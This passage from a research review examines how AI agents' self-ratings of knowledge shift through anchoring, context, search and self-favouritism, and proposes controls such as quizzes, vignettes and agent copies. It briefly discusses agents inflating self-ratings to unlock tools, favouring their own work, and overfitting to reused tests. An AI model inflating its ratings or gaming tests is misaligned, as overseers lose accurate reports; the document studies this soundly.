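| The standard gets stricter by 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| The agent settles halfway between its first rating and a fresh one | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The agent counts irrelevant material as 0.15 of extra knowledge | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| The standard gets stricter by 0.15 and irrelevant material adds 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

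If the agent gives its first rating a weight of w, and the rating it would have given afresh a weight of 1 − w, then:

**reported gain = (1 − w) × (fresh rating − first rating)**

Anchoring therefore shrinks gains and losses alike, whereas a stricter standard lowers every final rating.

An agent may rate itself too high because it overestimates its knowledge or because it applies a looser standard, and the additive model can't distinguish the two. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer definition of 0.80 might correct a loose standard but wouldn't help an agent that wrongly believes it meets the definition.

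### Judging the same work differently

The best evidence that context can change a standard comes from experiments in which models judge the same work in different contexts. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models score passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a search query. Each batch began with passages that were either all highly relevant or all irrelevant, and ended with the same fairly relevant ones. When each part had four passages, GPT-4 scored the later passages lower after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones on nine of the ten topics.

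Something similar might happen to an agent that reads expert work before rating its own. Defining every point on the scale in the prompt was not enough to keep the standard steady. But these are old models, and the effect wasn't universal. When the batches had eight passages in each part, Llama 2 70B gave slightly higher scores after highly relevant passages.

Earlier answers can also move a rating in the other direction. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, after 5 to 50 questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. On average, the models' verdicts moved about five percentage points towards the earlier answers. The effect was roughly twice as large on questions that a model had answered inconsistently when given no history. Five earlier questions had as much effect as fifty.

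Temkit's published average is negative, but the paper's formula makes a shift towards the earlier answers positive, so this section relies on the paper's written description for the direction. If that description is right, seeing good work can lower later scores, while having approved of it can raise them. The two studies used different models, scales and layouts, and don't show when each effect is stronger.

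Recent models also become stricter or more lenient because of text in their context. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had five Claude models write notes after a conversation with a user, then evaluate that user's work in a new session with the notes loaded. In some conversations, the user described a setback caused by feedback that had let errors through. In others, the user shared a painful event and asked for kindness.

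Notes about the harmful feedback lowered all five models' grades for strong solutions to olympiad maths problems by up to 0.21 on a 0-to-3 scale. With these notes, Claude Opus 4.7 also found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Notes about kindness raised the same model's grades for flawed solutions by 0.18.

The solutions and the models' weights were the same with and without the notes, so the notes caused the change. But at least part of the change looks like a demand effect. About 92% of the notes on harmful feedback contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, and a model could follow such a rule without changing its own view of what a good proof requires. The models were also judging someone else's work. Still, Empirica inserts similar text when it warns a model about past overconfidence, and these warnings could lower a rating in the same way.

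A model's earlier ratings may change how it uses the scale. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how they would feel about winning or losing sums from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They described the answers with a curve in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the sum raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the sum doubles the rating. The table shows the approximate exponents for GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, and the effect of doubling the sum, calculated from those exponents.

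| What the model could see | Exponent | Rise in rating when the sum doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One sum at a time | 0.16–0.20 | 12–15% |
| One sum at a time, plus its earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 | 27–47% |
| All the sums at once | 0.87–0.98 | 83–97% |

This is the closest published result to beta change, the recalibration of a scale. The sums stayed the same, but the models spread their ratings out more once they had something to compare them with. If ratings of knowledge behave similarly, an agent that gives its baseline rating in isolation and its final rating with the baseline in view is using two different scales.

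The earlier ratings appeared alongside the sums they referred to, so the change may have come from seeing the range of sums rather than the ratings themselves. Individual runs with the earlier ratings in view also varied widely. A feeling about winning £5 has no correct value, whereas an agent can check its rating of a codebase against what it has read.

### Standing by an earlier answer

An agent usually gives its final rating after committing to an answer or finishing a piece of work. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing a model its own answer makes it more confident.

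The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. It then answered each question again, with a prompt that showed either its first answer or "xx" in its place. This prompt also described a fictitious adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no opinion.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Across all conditions, showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21.

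Gemma received no new information when the adviser gave no opinion, so these cases give the clearest comparison. In them, its average confidence was almost exactly right when the first answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high when the answer was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested three explanations:

- **Copying.** In a task about which of two numbers was even, they replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it wasn't just repeating whatever it saw.
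- **Trusting the context over memory.** They invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still changed visible answers much less often than hidden ones (17.2% against 33.2%). This version is closer to an agent's situation, since an agent often has the relevant material in its context.
- **Ownership.** They told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

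So Gemma had to take the answer to be its own. This effect could inflate the reported gain in a before-and-after comparison, because the agent has its own finished work in context only at the final rating.

That would not be a change of standard. In this experiment, confidence is the probability that an option is correct, so it depends much less on an internal standard than a "know" rating does.

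This effect also differs from anchoring on a rating, because Gemma saw its earlier answer but not its earlier confidence. Anchoring on a baseline of 0.45 would lower an agent's final rating, while seeing its own finished work might raise it. An agent using Empirica can have both the earlier rating and the finished work in its context, and no published experiment seems to have compared the two effects.

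The experiment also suggests that an agent that rates itself much lower after a failed test may be overreacting to the failure, without having changed its standard. When the first answer was hidden, disagreement from the adviser changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified, while agreement changed it only about 1.1 times as much.

Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens rather than asking the models for a rating. Their models are also old. GPT-4o and o1-preview, like Gemma, were more likely to keep an answer they could see, but current agents may behave differently. Having a separate instance rate the work might remove this effect, though not overconfidence in general. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, raters were still far too optimistic about patches that another instance had written.

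In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked newer models follow-up questions such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" over five turns and tracked their stated confidence. Average confidence fell by 0.032 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and changed by less than 0.01 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test is too limited to settle whether earlier answers change a rating, because each model had only 15 questions in this condition and confidence on factual and technical questions was already close to 100%.

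The measurements may also be faulty. When Harshavardhan repeated the same questions in fresh contexts, Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005, although the model could not have learned from earlier attempts.

More generally, anchoring seems to persist in models that reason at length. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested such models for several human biases and found that their answers mostly shifted in the opposite direction from people's, except in the anchoring tests.

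One sentence of self-assessment can change what a model does next. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of a model's reasoning. The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool for help. Tool use was higher after the sentence expressing doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points across nine small and medium-sized models and two sets of questions.

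Most of the changed decisions did not suit the model's ability. A change was suitable if the model switched to asking for help with a question it got wrong alone, or to answering one it got right alone. The median share of suitable changes was 42%, only 2 percentage points higher than random changes would have produced.

The experiment measured decisions, not ratings, but an agent using Empirica writes a reason for its ratings. A confident reason at the baseline might lead the agent to investigate less, whether or not the confidence was justified.

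### Gathering text without finding the answer

A search gives an agent more to read even when none of the results contains the answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after training to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and code execution for maths problems.

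To separate confidence from accuracy, the table shows the model's average confidence on only the questions it got wrong in all three setups.

| Question set | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
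| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The restriction matters because search also made the model more accurate. On Natural Questions, it answered 15.5% of all questions correctly without search and 43.1% with trained search, so some rise in confidence across the whole set could have been justified. The questions in the table were chosen so that the tested gain is zero, but the difference between the two confidence ratings would still give a reported gain of 0.069.

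The rise may still be reasonable, because a model can't identify in advance which questions it will get wrong. If it had evidence that search had raised its success rate to 43%, but couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it should become more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones.

The more serious problem is that the model's confidence was too high from the start. Answering 15.5% of questions correctly doesn't justify a confidence of 0.879, and the model could have become much more accurate without needing to raise that figure. Its overconfidence across all the questions may even have shrunk, since its accuracy rose by 28 points while its confidence on the questions it always got wrong rose by only 7.

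Training also changes a model's weights, so the last column can't show what new context does by itself. The weights stay fixed only in the step from no tool to a prompted tool, where confidence rose by 0.022 on Natural Questions and 0.052 on HotpotQA. The significant increase that Xuan and colleagues report is the larger rise from no tool to trained search.

They attribute the difference between the tools to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search engine returns documents whether or not they help. After a search, the model may treat having searched as enough checking, or take documents that share words with the question as support for its answer.

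This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment also used search and code on different subjects, so differences between the questions could explain part of the contrast. On AIME 2024, the prompt to use code lowered accuracy from 12.2% to 4.4%, so a drop in confidence was justified.

The comparison used only this one 3-billion-parameter model, and no study seems to have repeated it on a much larger one. Kook, So and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Beyond Confidence: Test-Time Scaling for Multi-Turn Search Agents via Retrieval Grounding*. They ran five larger search agents, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, eight times on each question and calculated confidence from token probabilities.

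Tokens that an agent copied from a retrieved document had higher probabilities than its other tokens, because a word is easier to predict when it is already in the context. A high probability therefore shows that the agent copied the document with confidence, but it doesn't show that the document contained the right answer.

In Kook and colleagues' main analysis, half of the runs copied at least 93% of their content tokens from retrieved documents. On questions where all eight runs were wrong, average confidence was still 87% of its highest level, and the other models showed a similar pattern. When the researchers removed the documents from the context, the log-probabilities of copied tokens fell about twice as much as those of other tokens.

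These results support the idea that gathered text can inflate larger models' confidence, but they don't replicate the rise in stated confidence. The confidence score still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.837 in the main analysis.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions that had an answer, but worse at declining questions that didn't. This fits the idea that models mistake gathered material for knowledge. Models declined more often when the search results contained evidence against an answer, so the effect of search depended partly on what it retrieved.

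*TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that search helped on questions about economics and sport but often made no difference or did harm on questions about politics or about science and technology. It also cites a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions.

Added text can change a rating even when it doesn't come from a search. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked models to rate partial solutions from 0 to 99 and found that they gave the maximum more often when their context contained additional material. The models usually chose between 98 and 99, so the change in rating was very small.

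An agent could make a larger error of the same kind after a long research job, when it has many documents in its context but still can't answer the question. Empirica's comparison with evidence might not catch this error, because irrelevant findings in the log could also raise the evidence-based score.

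## Designs that separate real gain from changed ratings

Two ratings alone can't show why an agent's rating rose. Researchers who study people have tried to separate the possible causes by adding measurements or comparison groups, and several of their designs would also suit agents. No one seems to have used them on agents' ratings of what they have learned, so the agent versions described here are proposals. Because researchers can copy an agent, they can also use designs that aren't possible with people.

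### Informing the respondent before the first rating

An informed pretest gives beginners some experience of a skill before they first rate themselves. *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989) tested this with 58 dental students in communication skills training. The training was effective, and a behavioural test before the first self-rating prevented a response shift. The experiment was small, but it supports the idea that response shift comes from a lack of information at the start.

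The design assumes that the test gives people a standard without teaching them the skill, and that the training doesn't change that standard again.

An agent could answer a dozen practice questions before it predicts its score on a quiz. These should stay in its context for both ratings, because models in Blandfort and Pawar's study predicted higher accuracy when they could see the questions.

The agent might also use the practice questions to decide what to study. If the quiz repeats them, the tested gain will partly measure preparation for the quiz. Even well-chosen practice questions may leave gaps. In the login example, questions about tokens and routes would not show the agent that it also had to understand the session store.

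### Leaving out the first rating

Asking people to rate themselves before a course can change how they rate themselves afterward. Someone who has just rated their own listening skills may pay more attention to that part of the course, or try to stay consistent with their first rating. In an experiment with 37 hospital employees, *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* found that a first self-rating clearly affected later ones.

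The Solomon four-group design measures this effect. Researchers randomly decide who takes the course and, separately, who gets an assessment beforehand. Everyone gets the final assessment. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten studies that used the design, mostly in health education. The clearest sign of a problem came from a Norwegian study that trained students to give sex education to their peers. The table shows the share who reported, six months later, that they had used a condom at their most recent intercourse.

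| | Questionnaire at the start | No questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 43% |
| No training | 51% | 52% |
| Difference | +19 points | −9 points |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the first column, and the training would have seemed to help a lot. In the second column, there is no sign that it helped people who had not filled in the first questionnaire. However, the smallest group had only 49 people, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after 12 months. McCambridge and colleagues found little other evidence that first assessments changed a programme's effect, but too few good studies to rule it out. One of the ten studies found that the first questionnaire affected later knowledge scores.

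Part of the difficulty is sample size. With four equal groups, the estimate of how much the assessment changes the course's effect has twice the standard error of the estimate of the course's average effect. Estimating that change as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people.

The design also can't detect a change in rating standards that the course itself causes, a weakness Howard pointed out in ordinary control groups.

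With agents, the researcher would leave the baseline question out of half the runs. If an agent anchors on its first rating, its final ratings should be closer to the baseline ratings in runs that included the question than in runs that left it out.

### Rating a fixed description

A changed standard should also affect how a person rates somebody else. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) used this idea in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* to compare people in different countries. They asked how much say respondents had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Respondents then answered the same question about invented people, each described in a short passage called an anchoring vignette. One of these people, Moses, lacked clean drinking water, couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

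In surveys of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the Chinese respondents reported having more say, but 40% of them rated themselves below Moses, a character in one of the vignettes. When King and colleagues replaced each self-rating with its position among that person's ratings of the vignettes, the Mexican respondents scored higher. In a separate comparison of eyesight, self-ratings were almost the same in China and Slovakia. Adjusting for the vignette ratings showed worse eyesight in China, as did an eye-chart test.

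With two vignettes, a simple formula also corrects for a scale that has stretched:

**corrected rating = (self-rating − rating of the weaker vignette) ÷ (rating of the stronger vignette − rating of the weaker vignette)**

Suppose an agent first rates two described agents at 0.20 and 0.60 and itself at 0.40, halfway between them. After the work, it rates them at 0.30 and 0.80 and itself at 0.55. It is still halfway between them, so the reported gain of 0.15 disappears when its self-rating is measured against the other two.

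The method makes two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a given vignette as describing the same level. In *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues tested both assumptions with older people in England, using measures such as memory tests and walking speed. They rejected both for mental and physical functioning, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

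Response consistency can fail when people have a reason to distort only their own rating. Bago d'Uva and colleagues give the example of people out of work, who may understate their own health but have no reason to understate a stranger's. Similarly, an agent that needs a "know" rating of 0.70 to unlock its tools has a reason to inflate its own rating but not its rating of a described agent.

Models may also favour themselves. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had language models score selections of matched quality under different labels. Scores on four qualities were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the label attributed a selection to the model itself rather than to another. The actual source hardly affected the scores. For the two actual sources, scores averaged 4.92 and 4.91 under the "self" label and 4.50 and 4.48 under the "other" label.

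A preference of this kind would distort a before-and-after comparison less if it stayed constant. But the correction fails if the work makes the agent more lenient towards itself and not towards others.

Vignette equivalence may be harder to achieve. Suppose a vignette describes an agent that has read the login code but not the session store. After the rating agent finds the timing fault in the session store, it may correctly give the described agent a lower rating. The rating agent's standard hasn't changed, but it now understands the description better. Basing the vignette on a real agent with a known quiz score would help, because the researcher could check whether the new rating was more accurate than the old one.

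### Finding the question that moved

A model that Frans Oort published in 2005 looks for response shift in the answers to several related questions, without vignettes or a retrospective pretest. As Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2015) explain in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, it treats each answer as a sign of an underlying level that nobody observes directly, such as health:

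**average answer = intercept + loading × underlying level**

The intercept is the expected answer when the underlying level is zero, and the loading is how strongly the answer responds to that level. If we set the starting level to zero, the change in an average answer is:

**change = change in intercept + (change in loading × final level) + (original loading × final level)**

The last term is real change. A change in the intercept means people have recalibrated their answers to that question, as in beta change. A change in the loading means the question has become more or less important to the underlying concept. If a question starts or stops reflecting the concept, people have redefined the concept, as in gamma change.

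Suppose an agent rates four aspects of its understanding of a codebase, each with a loading of 1. Three ratings rise by 0.10 and the fourth by 0.30. The model counts the 0.10 rise shared by all four ratings as real change and the extra 0.20 in the fourth as recalibration. But if the agent raises all four ratings by 0.30 only because it is using a looser standard, the model counts the whole increase as real change.

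*Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) lists two assumptions: response shift affects only a minority of the questions, and most respondents shift in the same direction. An agent that becomes more lenient about everything violates the first assumption. With only two questions, the model can detect that one has shifted relative to the other, but can't identify which.

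Even when answers to a single question shift relative to the others, the cause may be a real change rather than a change in how people rate themselves. Verdam and colleagues applied the model to 485 cancer patients before and after the start of drug treatment. Patients reported fewer limitations with bathing or dressing relative to other physical activities, with an effect size of 0.51. They may have changed their idea of a limitation, or bathing and dressing may really have become easier relative to the other activities. Sébille and colleagues give a similar example, in which ratings of the most acute pain fall but ratings of general pain don't. The patients might have adapted to the pain or taken painkillers that work only on acute pain.

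Researchers reported a response shift in 26 of 35 applications of the model, according to *Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies*. That rate is hard to interpret because real changes in one symptom can produce the same pattern.

This method needs scales that all reflect one underlying quantity. Empirica's thirteen scales do not, since they include uncertainty, progress and the amount of changed code. A developer would do better to write several questions about knowledge alone and collect answers over many tasks. Adding a quiz score to the model, with the score's intercept and loading held fixed, would tie the underlying level to a measure that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

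### What copying an agent allows

Sébille and colleagues compared 11 methods for studying response shift and found none that was best overall. Many of the difficulties arise because a person can't both take a course and not take it, or forget a question at will after answering it. An agent with fixed weights can come much closer to doing these things, because researchers can save its state, start several copies from it and treat each copy differently.

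The saved state has to include the context, any external memory and the files the agent can change. All copies should run the same version of the model with the same settings. If the task uses a live website or database, the researcher needs a frozen version, or the copies may face different conditions.

A researcher can have one copy of the agent give the baseline rating and then stop, while a second copy starts work without seeing the question. This provides a first rating that can't influence the final one, which the Solomon design can't do for any individual person. A third copy can work with the baseline rating in view, and comparing its final rating with the second copy's shows the effect of having been asked.

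A copy of the agent can also take a quiz before the work begins and then stop. The agent that does the work gets no practice from the questions, so the same quiz can be used again at the end.

Copying an agent also means it doesn't have to imagine what would have happened without the work, because another copy can skip the work. People seem to find this judgement difficult. In *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, Lam and Valencia (2019) surveyed 81 graduate students about their research skills. They randomly asked students either how able they had been on joining their programme or how able they would be now if they had never joined. The two sets of answers were virtually identical. Perhaps the students would have learned nothing elsewhere, but Lam and Valencia doubt that the students could tell the two questions apart.

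A copy of an agent can also judge its starting point without having to remember it, if the researcher saves the notes and answers the agent produced at the start and has the copy rate them after the work. *Influence of objective measures on self-reports in a retrospective pretest-posttest design* (1985) reports two experiments with 152 Dutch undergraduates. The students' later ratings of their starting point reflected actual improvement more accurately than conventional ratings, but still depended on memory.

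This removes recall error, but the later agent may see mistakes in the notes only because it now knows the answers. The notes may also omit things that the earlier agent knew from its training. To avoid favouritism, the researcher should label the notes the same way for every copy, preferably as another agent's.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent about to study a codebase predicts that it will score 45% on a fixed quiz. The researcher saves the agent's state and makes copies. Some copies study the codebase, while the others do an unrelated job of about the same length. All the copies can still see the first prediction.

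The researcher then copies each agent again, so that both copies have finished the same work. The researcher asks one copy "What did you learn?" before requesting a new prediction, and gives the other a neutral prompt that requests only the prediction.

| Final question | Without relevant work | With relevant work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What did you learn?" | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Neutral | 50 | 80 | 30 |
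| Difference | 10 | 10 | |

A tool that uses the learning question would report a gain of 45 points, from 45 to 90, but only 30 of those points come from the work. Repetition accounts for 5, because the prediction rises from 45 to 50 when the agent answers a neutral question again without having studied the codebase. The learning question adds the other 10.

Further copies predict another agent's quiz score from a description that stays the same. Copies without the relevant work predict 50 and copies with it predict 62, so 12 of the 30 points may come from a looser standard. Other copies take the quiz themselves and score 40% without the work and 55% with it, a measured gain of 15 percentage points.

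| Part of the reported gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 50 − 45 | 5 |
| Wording of the final question | 60 − 50 | 10 |
| Possible looser standard | 62 − 50 | 12 |
| Tested gain | 55 − 40 | 15 |
| Unexplained | 30 − 12 − 15 | 3 |
| **Reported gain** | **90 − 45** | **45** |

The agent did learn, but the tested gain is only a third of what it reported.

This calculation assumes that the effects add up without changing one another. The first table supports this for work and wording, since the learning question adds 10 points in both columns. If agents without the work had instead answered the learning question with 52, the wording would be worth 2 points without the work and 10 with it, and the work would be worth 30 or 38 points depending on the question used. There would then be no single correct way to divide the total, and the report should give all four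 predictions.

*In randomization we trust?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) argues that additivity is a doubtful assumption in trials of programmes meant to change people's behaviour. The assumption is no safer with agents just because they are easy to copy. For instance, the example doesn't test whether seeing the first prediction held back the later ones, which would require another set of copies that never made a first prediction.

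The 12 points for a looser standard also depend on response consistency. If the work made the agent rate the described agent 12 points more generously but itself only 5 points more generously, the table overstates the change in standard and leaves too little unexplained. Having copies of the agent rate its saved early notes would provide another check. If the standard loosened by 12 points, copies that did the work should rate those notes about 12 points higher than copies that didn't.

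Calling the change a "looser standard" may also be wrong. If the description comes from a real agent that scored 50%, the work made the prediction less accurate, but if that agent scored 62%, the work corrected it.

The subtraction also requires equal units. A predicted point must mean the same as a point on the quiz, and a 12-point rise from 50 must be comparable to a 12-point rise near 80. The example partly meets this requirement because it asks for a percentage score on a particular quiz. A "know" rating from 0 to 1 would not meet it.

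The 3 unexplained points may be noise. Suppose each average comes from 25 independent runs and individual results have a standard deviation of 5 points. Each average then has a standard error of 1 point. The unexplained part combines six averages, so its standard error is the square root of 6, or about 2.4 points, and a result of 3 could easily arise by chance.

### Making the tested gain reliable

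The example treats the quiz as the best measure of knowledge, so a weak quiz would make the calculation unreliable. Someone other than the agent should write it, and the agent shouldn't see the questions or the marks while it works.

On a short quiz, a chance gain can look like learning. Suppose an agent's score on a 20-question quiz rises from 8 to 11, or from 40% to 55%, with five answers changing from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a result at least this favourable would occur 23% of the time. With 100 questions, 25 improvements and 10 losses would produce the same percentages, but a result at least that favourable would occur less than 1% of the time under the same assumption.

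*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to decide whether an agent has really improved itself. It addresses a problem with reusing the same test. Each result influences the developers' next change, so the agent can become better at that test without becoming better at the task.

In the REUSE method, the agent learns only whether the software kept a change, not the change's score or which test items it got wrong. This limits what the agent can discover about the test. If the software keeps two changes in ten rounds, each chosen from eight candidates, there are 2,880 possible histories (45 pairs of rounds × 8 × 8). REUSE sets its standard of evidence high enough to cover all of them, so later improvements generally have to be larger to pass.

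Sun and colleagues had a small language model propose changes to a program that classified forest cover, over 200 rounds, and measured real improvement on 50,000 separate examples. With the other methods, up to 20.7% of the changes kept were not real improvements. With REUSE, every change kept was a real improvement, and the final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. REUSE's guarantee requires test items that played no part in development, so a developer can't apply it to a benchmark the agent has already practised on.

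For an agent that keeps its notes from earlier quizzes, the researcher needs parallel forms, which are quizzes of equal difficulty with different questions. Half of the runs should start with form A and half with form B. If B turns out to be 5 points easier, the measured gain will be 5 points too high in the runs that start with A and 5 points too low in the runs that start with B.

Repeated runs of one task show how much an agent's results vary on that task, but no number of runs can show whether it learns from other kinds of work. A claim about an agent's general ability to learn therefore needs evidence from many tasks, and its stated uncertainty should reflect how much the results differ between tasks.

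### Letting the agent decline a question

Researchers can also infer how much an agent thinks it knows from which questions it chooses to answer. Suppose a right answer on the quiz earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point and declining to answer scores zero. The agent should answer whenever it thinks its chance of being right is above 50%.

Letting agents decline questions, and deducting points for wrong answers, could help distinguish an agent that has loosened its standard for "know" from one that wrongly believes it has improved. For example, two agents' "know" ratings might rise from 0.50 to 0.80 while their ability stays the same. One declines as many questions as before, which suggests that it now uses the scale differently. The other starts answering nearly everything and loses points, so it behaves as if it knew more than it does.

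Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, ran a related test on models released in 2024 and 2025. In the Delegate Game, a model tried to get the most right answers for its team by either answering each question itself or passing it to a fictitious teammate whose record it had seen. Ackerman compared these choices with whether the model had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test.

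Many of the models tended to keep questions they could answer, but the correlation was weak. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as the subject and length of the question, the strongest correlation was 0.3. It rose to nearly 0.5 when Ackerman used the uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities instead of whether its answer was right. Newer models generally did better, so current ones may be better at this.

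The number of questions a model passes on depends on its willingness to delegate as well as its self-knowledge. Some models are reluctant, and a few hesitated even when the teammate had answered everything correctly. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same research, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much and GPT-4.1 too little. The pattern was similar when models could decline a question instead, so it probably didn't come from misjudging the teammate. Researchers who let an agent decline questions should also have a copy of the agent answer them, to find out whether it was right to decline.

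Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, shows why even a behavioural measure needs a control for wording. Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could anticipate what it would say should avoid repeating itself. But models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different, even at a temperature of 0. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, telling the model that its response had been "lost in transmission", and counted only the changes beyond those seen in that version. Some recent models had modest success, but for all except the GPT models, at least one of the other strategies tested could explain the results.

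### A minimum reporting protocol

Few developers will run every comparison described above. The most useful addition is a quiz that the agent doesn't write or mark, followed by a no-work control with the same final question. Much of the rest is cheap, because one finished piece of work can supply copies for several short questions. A report that claims an agent has learned something should include at least the following:

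1. The exact wording, scale and order of the questions before and after the work, along with the model version and settings.
2. What the agent could see at each rating, including its earlier ratings, notes, test results and any threshold it had to meet.
3. Its scores before and after the work on a held-out quiz, with the number of questions and how many answers changed in each direction.
4. The ratings of a no-work control that received the same final question, and of copies that received a neutral one.
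5. Ratings, with and without the work, of at least two fixed descriptions of other agents whose quiz scores are known.
6. The number of tasks and of runs per task, with the uncertainty in every average and an account of any runs left out.
7. The reported gain and the tested gain as separate figures. Where there is no tested gain, the report should call the difference a change in self-rating, not learning.
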